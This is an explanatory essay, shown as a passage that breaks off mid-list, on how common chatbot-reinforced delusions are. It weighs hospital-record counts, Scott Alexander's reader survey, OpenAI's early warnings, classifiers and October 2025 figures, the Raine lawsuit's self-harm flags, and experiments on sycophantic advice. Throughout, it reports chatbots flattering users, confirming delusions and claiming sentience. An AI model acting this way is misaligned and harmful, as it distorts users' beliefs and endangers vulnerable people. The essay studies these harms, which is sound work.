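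Both searches support the claim that severe harm was rare among psychiatric patients, or at least that doctors rarely recorded it. But Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks the problem is more common than most people believe.

### Alexander's survey of his readers

Hospital records miss anyone who never sees a doctor. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count those people too, by asking others who knew them. He described the results in a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, titled *In Search Of AI Psychosis*.

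He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to answer than anyone else. He received 4,156 responses. The main question was whether the reader or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the respondents, 98.1% said no and 1.7% said yes. A few knew of more than one case, which brought the total to 77.

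Alexander then estimated how many people his 4,156 readers were answering for. He assumed that each had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which gave 150 people per reader and 623,400 in total. Dividing 77 by 623,400 gives about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The assumption of 150 people looks doubtful, but Alexander tested it by also asking how many people close to the reader had an identical twin or were called Michael, then comparing the results with the known rates. The two figures were 0.3% and 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% and 1.3% for Michaels. He was surprised that they matched so well.

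The test suggests that he estimated the size of his readers' circles about right, but it can't show that they would know about a friend's delusion. People know which of their friends are named Michael, but a friend who thinks he has woken a conscious being may have told only the chatbot.

Alexander also asked readers to describe the cases. Sixty-six descriptions were clear enough to classify, and he set aside six that did not sound psychotic, such as people treating an AI as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 like this:

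| What the reader described | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| A diagnosed psychotic illness before the AI use | 19 |
| Other major risk factors, such as certain drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors; odd new beliefs, but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors; apparently full psychosis | 6 |

The last group makes up a tenth of the 60. If "AI psychosis" means only cases like these, Alexander's estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 people a year.

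This stricter rate depends on six people described by friends or relatives, so the true figure could easily be half or double by chance alone. The rate may also be too high, because "no known risk factors" means only that the reader didn't mention any, and people don't always know about a friend's diagnosis. Alexander's readers use AI more than most people, but are also richer and better educated, and he could not say whether these differences would raise or lower the result. He offers his numbers as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, made when nobody else had tried to produce one.

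If these low rates held for the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week in spring 2025, there would be 50,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 5,000 by the strict one. The New York Times had found nearly 50 by late November. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which suggests a still larger number. So even if only a tiny share of users came to serious harm, the public may have heard about almost none of them.

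### Were these people already vulnerable?

In Alexander's survey, 38 of the 60 people had a psychotic illness or some other major risk factor before they used AI. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot had mostly worsened existing symptoms. Both findings are what we would expect if the harm fell mainly on people who were already vulnerable.

Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, explains in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often starts when a person with an underlying vulnerability goes through something like a breakup, a job loss or their first use of a strong drug. The same page cites data from RAND, a research organisation, that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis also most often begins at those ages, so even if chatbots had no effect, a good share of young people in a first episode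 would have been confiding in one beforehand. Since tens of people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year anyway, Alexander's strict rate would add only a little to the total.

Alexander suggests how a chatbot might trigger delusions, by analogy with bipolar disorder. Mania keeps people awake, but in people prone to it, lost sleep can also bring on mania, so a few late nights finishing a work report can be enough to start an episode. Delusions may reinforce themselves in a similar way. A chatbot makes someone a little surer of an odd idea, the excitement keeps them awake, lack of sleep muddles their thinking, and they become surer still. Most people who miss a night's sleep are just tired the next day. If only a few people are prone to this spiral, that would explain why few of the many people who use chatbots become ill.

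His other comparison, *folie à deux*, fits less well with the idea that only a few people are at risk. In this rare condition, someone who lives with a psychotic person and sees almost nobody else comes to share their delusion. Separating the two usually cures the second person. Alexander thinks that many people keep their beliefs sensible mainly by staying in line with the people around them, and could drift if a chatbot became most of their social life. This vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, and almost anyone can become isolated for a while.

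Vulnerability helps to explain who became ill, but it doesn't show that they would have become ill without the chatbot. Torous describes a patient who is managing a diagnosed mental illness well, then begins a fake romance with a chatbot that keeps them up all night, and withdraws from other people. He would call the chatbot an amplifier here, although the patient might have stayed well without it. Vanderbilt's 64% could include many people like this.

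The large share of first episodes at Vanderbilt is just as hard to interpret. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis find the experience confusing and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot that gives them a bad answer might turn a mild problem into a serious one, or they might just happen to be using it while the illness takes its course.

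Vulnerabilities are also easy to find after the fact. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. They present the case as a new psychosis, which counters the claim that chatbots only worsen existing illness. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, so a sceptic can blame either of those, just as a sceptic can blame cannabis in Brooks's case. However, a great many people take stimulants, sleep badly, smoke cannabis or are grieving, and if they all count as vulnerable, the vulnerable are not a small group.

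In some cases the chatbot was probably one cause among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* presents the chatbot as an influence on the patient's behaviour and willingness to accept treatment, but not as the main cause of the illness. López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, where Pierre works, hope to learn more from patients' chat logs. The logs could at least help to establish whether a patient's thinking was disordered before the long conversations began.

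### Was this the normal way to find a rare harm?

Doctors often learn of a new or rare condition from case reports, detailed accounts of single patients, which Dolan (2025) describes as medicine's early detection system. After his 2023 editorial, Østergaard received many messages from chatbot users and especially from their relatives. His plan for studying chatbots, described in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, also starts with case reports from clinical practice. The searches of hospital records came later.

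This view reasonably explains why the extreme cases were noticed first. If a harm is both severe and rare, the first sign of it is likely to be a striking case. Rare side effects of medicines are often discovered this way, and nobody concludes that the medicine is secretly harming all the other patients.

The severe cases would still attract attention first if the harm was severe for a few people and mild for a great many, so the order of discovery does not help to show whether the harm was confined to a few. A doctor who prescribes a drug also knows that the patient is taking it, but nobody prescribes ChatGPT, so a doctor learns that a patient uses it only if the patient or a relative mentions it or the doctor thinks to ask.

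### Who the counts leave out

A person could be among the 38 Danish patients only if they were in psychiatric care and a member of staff knew about the chatbot and wrote it down. This probably happened in only a small fraction of cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites surveys of the general public in Germany and Britain, and of chatbot users in the United States, in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. If Danish psychiatric patients did so at even a tenth of the lowest rate, about 1,350 of them would have used chatbots this way, compared with the 181 notes that mention chatbots.

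The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may also mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Their doctor then knows that they use ChatGPT, but not that it has been agreeing with their delusions. Missing information also affects Vanderbilt's comparison group, since some of the 28 patients with no recorded chatbot use may have been using one without anyone asking.

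Severe harm would still be rare even if the records missed many cases. If Vanderbilt had recorded only one case in ten, the true figure would be about 1 patient in 770. The bigger problem is that the record searches and Alexander's survey were both designed to find people who were visibly unwell.

Brooks might well not have counted as a case at Vanderbilt, because his therapist did not think he was psychotic. His friend Louis also believed in the theory, so he would presumably have reported no cases if he had taken Alexander's survey that month. Alexander acknowledges that his estimate covers only psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

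*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, lists even less obvious harms. Some users lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively, withdraw from other people or think about little else. Others have "spiritual awakening" experiences, which can be profoundly destabilizing although nobody classes them as mental illness. A search for psychosis would miss most of these people.

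The 16 people in Alexander's survey with odd new beliefs and otherwise normal lives come closest to this group. However, the survey question was about psychosis, so readers had little reason to report a friend who had only become keen on crystals. Alexander suspects that millions of outwardly ordinary people have eccentric theories. One of his relatives, a happily married retired businessman, has an alternative to the theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. After years of apparent inactivity, he is working on it again, seemingly with a chatbot's help. Alexander is sure that the chatbot did not give him the theory, but it has made the theory much easier to research and write about. Chatbots could encourage a million people like him without any of them appearing in Vanderbilt's patient records.

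ScienceAlert expresses the common view that chatbots are helpful or, at worst, harmless for most users. That may well be true, and the burden of proof should be on anyone who claims that ordinary users are being harmed. But counts of severe cases are not evidence for this view. If chatbots had made every user slightly more confident in their own opinions, Bergson would still have found 28 patients and Alexander 77 cases. Testing the view would require comparing ordinary users with similar people who do not use chatbots, which none of these studies attempted.

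Altman does not seem to think the rare cases are the whole problem either. In the same August 2025 post, he called encouraging delusions an extreme case where it was fairly clear what to do, and added that "the concerns that worry me most are more subtle". Fortune (2025) reported that in an interview with Tucker Carlson the next month, he was most unsettled by the small cultural shifts that spread when millions of people talk to the same system every day. His example was ChatGPT's cadence and its overuse of em dashes.

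## The view that the harm was foreseen and measurable but nobody was measuring

The psychiatrists and Alexander had to work from cases that somebody had already noticed because, unlike OpenAI, they could not see ordinary users' conversations. On a third view, the public learned of chatbot-reinforced delusions from deaths and hospital stays because OpenAI didn't look for the harm, even though people had warned about it for years and the company had the means to find it. On this view, relying on extreme cases was a choice, and a more careful company would have measured the harm before it was sued.

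The strength of this view depends on how specific the warnings were and whether OpenAI could have found delusions before victims' cases showed it what to look for.

### The early warnings

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The company let other developers build on its language model, including Replika, whose app gives people an AI friend. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with these friends. According to Adler, the former safety researcher, when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their AI friends to cope with depression and suicidal feelings.

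Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

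She had foreseen that people would depend on a chatbot and that it would give dangerous advice to someone in distress. That is close to what Adam Raine's parents allege. It is much less like what happened to Allan Brooks, who was not in distress when he asked about pi.

The warnings about sycophancy are closer to Brooks's case. In 2021 a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy. Such a test can be as simple as asking a model the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and checking whether the answer changes to suit them. Some AI experts told the New York Times they were astounded that OpenAI had no test of its own by April 2025.

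Researchers at OpenAI knew about the problem. Four of them co-wrote *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dated March 25, 2025. Its introduction cites research showing that chatbots tend to echo a user's beliefs rather than stick to the facts. OpenAI released GG, the first of the two flattering versions of GPT-4o, two days after the study's date.

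Only one of the early warnings was about delusions. In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his reasoning. Østergaard thought the strain of feeling that a chatbot is alive while knowing it is a machine could set off psychosis in such people, and that the danger would be greater if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas.

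He had no verified cases, so he described hypothetical ones. One imaginary patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Another had worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet from climate change. The second closely resembles a real patient he described three years later, who thought he could protect Europe from American tariffs.

This was an impressive prediction, but Østergaard had little to base it on. He told Aarhus University that it began as a "gut feeling" after he had tried the chatbots himself. A later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes the 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation", and Østergaard (2025) is titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. Few people seem to have paid attention at first. The 2023 editorial got roughly 100 views a month until May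 2025, then more than 1,300 in June, when newspapers were reporting real cases.

Østergaard also could not check his prediction. He wanted case reports, interviews with affected people, and experiments that varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its users. None of these would have shown how common the harm was among ordinary users, because he would have needed their conversations to measure that.

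### What OpenAI and MIT studied in 2024

OpenAI began studying its users' emotional lives in 2024, so it is not quite true that nobody was measuring. The study was prompted by ChatGPT's new advanced voice mode, which sighed, paused for breath and flirted during a public demonstration. Outside testers found themselves thanking it, and some said "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI had never studied users' attachment to ChatGPT, so it teamed up with MIT.

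In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the half of the work that studied real customers. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of advanced voice mode on at least one day, with randomly chosen users of the same feature. In November 2024 they showed both groups a pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. People chose whether to answer, so the survey may have missed those who were most attached, or those who hardly cared.

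The researchers then examined over 3 million conversations without reading any of them. They wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five covered broad themes such as loneliness or dependence, and the other 20 covered details such as whether ChatGPT had used a pet name or whether the user preferred the chatbot to human company.

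Among about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke in English, the majority rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth of users for each classifier set it off regularly, and a few did so in more than half their chats. Phang and colleagues therefore warned that the effects "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform", and urged companies to study their heaviest users separately.

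None of the 25 classifiers checked whether a user held a false belief or whether ChatGPT was encouraging one. The closest checked whether ChatGPT claimed to be sentient, which is relevant to the people who thought they had woken a conscious being. This part of the study also covered only voice conversations, whereas Brooks typed 90,000 words.

Even so, it is strong evidence that OpenAI could have looked for delusions. By the end of 2024 the company had software that could search millions of conversations without a person reading them, and it knew who its heaviest users were. A classifier for delusions would have needed new instructions and some examples to test it on. It would have made more mistakes than a classifier for pet names, because software can't easily distinguish a delusion from a science-fiction plot, but a rough classifier would have been better than none.

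### The month-long trial

The other half of the work was a trial in which 2,539 paid volunteers agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Some people discussed personal matters, such as what they were grateful for, some discussed impersonal ones, and some chose their own subject.

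Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. The table gives the main results and the kind of evidence for each.

| Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice or text | With equal time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and dependent and had less problematic use | Random assignment, then an adjustment for time |
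| Personal subjects or a free choice | With equal time spent, people given personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent | Random assignment, then an adjustment for time |
| Everyone, before and after | People were less lonely but also socialised less | No comparison with people who used no chatbot |
| Heavier or lighter use | Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less, and had more dependence and problematic use | Correlation |
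| More or less trust in the chatbot | People who trusted it more were more dependent on it | Correlation |

The first two results are the best supported, but they are less secure than results from a randomised trial usually are. The researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which depended partly on the version they were given. People with the engaging voice used it for about six minutes a day, and those with text for just over four. Once an analysis adjusts for something the treatment has changed, it no longer compares groups that differ only by chance. The study also lost more than 60% of its volunteers, which weakens the results further because people who disliked the experience may have been more likely to leave.

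The differences were also small, with voice users scoring about a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale of dependence. Their advantages faded with longer daily use, and people who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice did worse than text users on two of the four measures.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes received the most attention, but the trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the link could come from isolated people seeking company. Fang and colleagues adjusted for where each person had started, and the link remained. But someone who lost a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and so used the chatbot more, and adjusting for starting scores would not correct for that. The trial therefore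 gives reason to worry about heavy use but does not show that it causes harm.

The trial could provide almost no evidence about delusions, because none of its four questionnaires asked about them. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while Brooks spent about 14 hours. The researchers watched for extreme use throughout and saw none. At Alexander's looser estimate of 1 case per 10,000 people a year, they would have had to run the trial more than 130 times to expect a single case, even if they had tested everyone for psychosis.

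The researchers had also expected realistic speech to draw people in more than text would, so they concentrated on voice. In the trial, however, text produced the most emotional conversations. This counts against the view that the harm was foreseen. OpenAI had taken a warning seriously enough to run a careful study of nearly 1,000 people, but the study was about a different feature from the one that caused trouble a few months later.

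### The alleged flags in Adam Raine's conversations

OpenAI did know what signs of suicide risk to look for, and Raine's parents allege that its software detected them. Its moderation system scores text and images for how likely they are to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, the system flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint.

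The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's records showed that he was 16 and that by March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. It says the company never ended any of his conversations, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for the text of a copyrighted book. His parents learned what he had been discussing by searching his devices after his death. The complaint argues that without that search, OpenAI's part in his death would never have become known.

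OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied in court that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it.

The complaint presents the 377 flags as recorded by OpenAI's systems during the conversations, but they may have been produced later. It also cites scores from the company's Moderation API, a version of the tool that outside developers can use, so the family's lawyers could have run the saved chats through it themselves. If so, the figures would still be damaging because they would show what OpenAI's software could detect, but they would not show that anyone at the company received an alert.

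According to the complaint, the tool also made at least one terrible mistake when it gave the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, a score of 0% for self-harm. A person who had read the previous months of conversation would have been very unlikely to give it that score, so the family has a good argument that OpenAI should have examined patterns across a user's chats as well as single messages.

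If the allegation is right, there was data showing the danger for months, and nobody acted on it. Adler makes a similar claim about the unused classifiers in Brooks's case. Both accounts come from critics of the company. They are consistent with the New York Times's report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress, because software can score a message without anybody looking at the score.

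### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI finally examined a sample of conversations for signs of mental illness. It published the results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It also reported how much less often ChatGPT's replies now broke the company's new guidelines for such conversations.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a given week | Fall in unwanted replies in real use since August | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians on hard cases |
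| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one of the three groups, so adding the groups together would count those people more than once.

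These figures are the best evidence for the third view. OpenAI published the estimates less than three months after releasing GPT-5, and it used the same basic approach as in 2024, which was to analyze a large number of conversations automatically. That earlier work makes it unlikely that a technical obstacle prevented OpenAI from measuring sooner.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The August version followed the new guidelines only 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so bad replies would have been far less common in ordinary use. But the August version was supposed to be less flattering, and without the test OpenAI might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

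The claimed improvement of 65% to 80% is measured against that August version, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o gave bad replies in the spring, when Brooks was using it. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then measured how well it did so. The clinicians, who provide a more independent check, found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o and agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgments.

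The 0.07% figure is even easier to misread because it counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, including people who would have shown them without ChatGPT. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* notes that automated analysis may affect the figure's validity.

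OpenAI's estimate could also be too low. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The estimate is also for emergencies, so it might not have included someone like Brooks.

To learn whether ChatGPT was causing any of this, OpenAI would need to compare the share of users with signs of psychosis between versions, because a figure for one period cannot show a rise or a fall. If that share had risen after GG came out and fallen when GPT-5 replaced it, that would be real evidence of harm.

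### Would OpenAI have known what to measure?

The main difficulty for this view is that OpenAI looked for psychosis after the emails to Altman, the newspaper stories and the Raine lawsuit, when victims had already shown it what to look for. In a post of October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which had not included them before.

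Someone at OpenAI could have read Østergaard's editorial in 2023 and written a classifier for delusions. But such predictions don't include how often the harm will occur, and a company with hundreds of millions of users receives many of them. Krueger warned about dependence. OpenAI's staff discussed manipulation after the Bing chatbot declared its love to a columnist in 2023, and advanced voice mode made them worry about attachment. In hindsight, it is easy to remember that Østergaard, a psychiatrist, was right and forget all the people whose worries never came true.

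That excuse is much weaker for sycophancy. OpenAI could have known that flattery was a problem without waiting for someone to be harmed, because its own Model Spec discouraged it and a competitor had been testing for it since 2022. The company could have measured how often each version of GPT-4o agreed with false statements before releasing it.

OpenAI could also have learned more from the A/B tests it was already running on versions of GPT-4o. Applying the existing classifiers to those conversations would have shown whether HH made people more dependent than the version it replaced, and random assignment would have made the result far more trustworthy than the link with heavy use in the MIT trial. Phang and colleagues believed that users should knowingly agree to take part in experiments on their emotional well-being, which is a reasonable limit, but this analysis would have used tests that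 were already under way. A short test would probably have missed a delusion that takes three weeks to build, but it might have detected greater dependence.

A poor score for sycophancy could have stopped HH before its release, and OpenAI could have weighed that score against GG's gains in maths and coding when it decided to bring GG back. But OpenAI could not have predicted from any of this how many people would come to believe they had broken the world's encryption.

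## Do extreme cases show what is happening to ordinary users?

People who hold these three views mostly accept the same facts about Allan Brooks and the other known cases, but they disagree about how chatbots affect everyone else. A few hundred serious cases might mean that chatbots have slightly distorted the thinking of millions of people, or that they badly affected a few hundred people and did not affect the rest. Epidemiologists have debated a similar question about blood pressure, drinking and depression since the 1980s.

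### Rose's argument about populations

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that the causes of individual cases of a disease can differ from the causes of its rate in a population. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001) illustrates this with a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking might cause nearly all the lung cancer there, but it couldn't explain why one person got the disease and another did not. Researchers who compared patients with healthy people would find only what made the patients more susceptible, and might conclude that lung cancer was genetic. To discover that smoking was the cause, they would need to look at a population that smoked less.

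Research on chatbots could go wrong in the same way. If researchers compare users who became deluded with users who didn't, they will probably find more sleep loss, isolation and past illness among the deluded. But both groups used chatbots, so the comparison can't show whether chatbots also changed the users who didn't become deluded.

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, tested Rose's idea on samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. They compared each population's average blood pressure with its share of people who had high blood pressure, and did the same for body mass index (weight adjusted for height) and for alcohol and salt intake. The averages and shares rose together, with correlations of 0.97 for alcohol, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for salt, where 1 is the highest possible. They concluded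 that such distributions "move up and down as a whole".

Rose (1993), in *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, applied the argument to psychiatry. British regions with higher average scores on a psychological distress questionnaire also had more people who scored high enough to count as cases, with a correlation of 0.92. Rose compared the cases to the visible part of an iceberg, whose size depends on the size of the whole. Using an American survey, he estimated that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression might occur in people whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis.

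If chatbot-reinforced delusions followed this pattern, the known cases would imply a great deal of milder distortion among ordinary users, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Part of Rose and Day's correlation is automatic, because heavy drinkers raise their own country's average. Rose also wrote that more data were needed to show how far the pattern extended, and his psychiatric examples were alcohol, dementia and general distress, not delusions.

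Distributions can also change shape as they move. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which analysed surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that the heaviest women had gained much more weight than the thinnest, whose weight had barely changed. For similar reasons, Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubt that shifting a whole population is the best way to prevent obesity. If the upper end of a distribution can move much more than the rest, a rise in extreme cases is a poor guide to what has happened in the middle.

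### Three ways to get the same news

A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from a count of cases. Suppose we could score everyone on how firmly they hold grandiose false beliefs, and the scores formed a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that anyone who scores more than 3 standard deviations above the average before anyone used a chatbot has a crisis that other people can see. At that point, 0.135% of people, or 1,350 in a million, are past the threshold.

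If chatbots raised everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, few people would notice the change in themselves or their friends. But the threshold would then be only 2.8 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.256% of people would be past it, nearly doubling the number of crises. For each new crisis, more than 800 people would have changed by the same small amount without having one.

A similar rise can come from a large effect on a few people. Suppose chatbots do nothing to 99% of users and raise the scores of the other 1% by 2 standard deviations. Anyone in that 1% who started more than 1 standard deviation above the average, as about 16% of people do, now has a crisis. Together with the people who would have had a crisis anyway, they make up about 0.29% of the population. Raising everyone's score by about 0.24 standard deviations would produce the same figure.

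A third possibility is that chatbots might shift everyone by 0.24 while the company prevents the crises, for instance by recognising users who are close to the threshold and steering them back. Nearly everyone's beliefs would still have changed as much as before. But the number of cases would fall to about its old level, since some people would still become ill for other reasons, and nobody looking at that number would see a problem.

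| | No effect | Everyone shifts by 0.24 | 1% shift by 2 | Everyone shifts by 0.24, crises prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past 3 standard deviations (visible crisis) | 0.135% | 0.29% | 0.29% | None |
| Past 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Past 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Average change per person | 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 | About 0.24 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a scale. But they show that two populations can have the same number of crises even when the average influence on people differs by a factor of twelve. To tell them apart, we would need to count people with much milder beliefs, whom hospitals and newspapers have no reason to record.

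Rose knew about the third possibility and thought little of it. Doctors usually concentrate on the people at highest risk, which he compared to controlling icebergs by sending warships to shoot off the visible parts. He wrote that nobody had ever managed to cut off the top of a distribution in this way, largely because doctors are bad at predicting who will become ill. A chatbot company may be better placed, because it has the conversations and can change the chatbot's replies during them. OpenAI's changes of October 2025 concentrated on conversations with signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or heightened attachment to the chatbot. This was a sensible priority, but success in those conversations would not show that ChatGPT had stopped flattering other users.

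Many of the people in the hospital searches and in Alexander's survey were already ill or at risk, but a small effect on everybody would produce the same pattern. If everyone shifted by 0.24, the only new cases would be people who were already within 0.24 of the threshold, and all of them would look vulnerable. The victims' medical histories therefore don't show that chatbots do little to healthy people.

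Brooks's case is harder to explain as a small, uniform shift across users. He had no history of mental illness, yet within three weeks he was warning the National Security Agency about his theory. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation does not change a person that much. At least some people changed far more, so a small uniform shift can't be the full explanation, though it could also be happening.

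### Flattering advice given to ordinary people

Experiments can avoid the problem by starting with people who have had no crisis. The best so far are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

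The researchers first measured how much chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do about 48% more often than human advisers did.

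In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels. Cheng and colleagues randomly gave each person a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a live chatbot, which the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

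Participants then rated how far they had been in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got flattering replies rated themselves higher, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattering ones.

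These effects are too large to come from a few unusually fragile people. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody's answer can move by more than 6 points, so if only 1% of participants had been open to influence, the two groups' averages could have differed by at most 0.06. The actual difference in the live chat was 1.04, so at least one participant in six must have answered differently because of which chatbot they got, and probably many more did. By the same reasoning, the advice must have changed what at least a quarter of people wrote in their letters.

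The researchers also found no personal trait that accounted for the effect, which held after they adjusted for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. People who saw the adviser as objective were influenced more. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much. They also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so OpenAI's A/B test would have favoured this chatbot too.

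It is less clear how much we can learn about delusions from the experiments. Thinking you were right in a row with your sister is an ordinary mistake that people made long before chatbots. The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. The researchers also measured the effect after only a single exchange, so the results do not show whether it fades by the next morning or builds up over months of daily use.

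Cheng and colleagues mainly report averages, which can hide how much the effect varies between people. An average difference of one point could mean that everybody moved by one point, or that a third of people moved by three and the rest didn't move. The experiments rule out the claim that flattery works on only a tiny minority, at least for judgments like these, but they don't show that it works on everyone to a similar degree.

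### Could a perfectly rational user become deluded?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, approached the question with a simulation. Their user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning that she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she believes about its source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, for example, and starts out at 50/50. In the simulation the truth is that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

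1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
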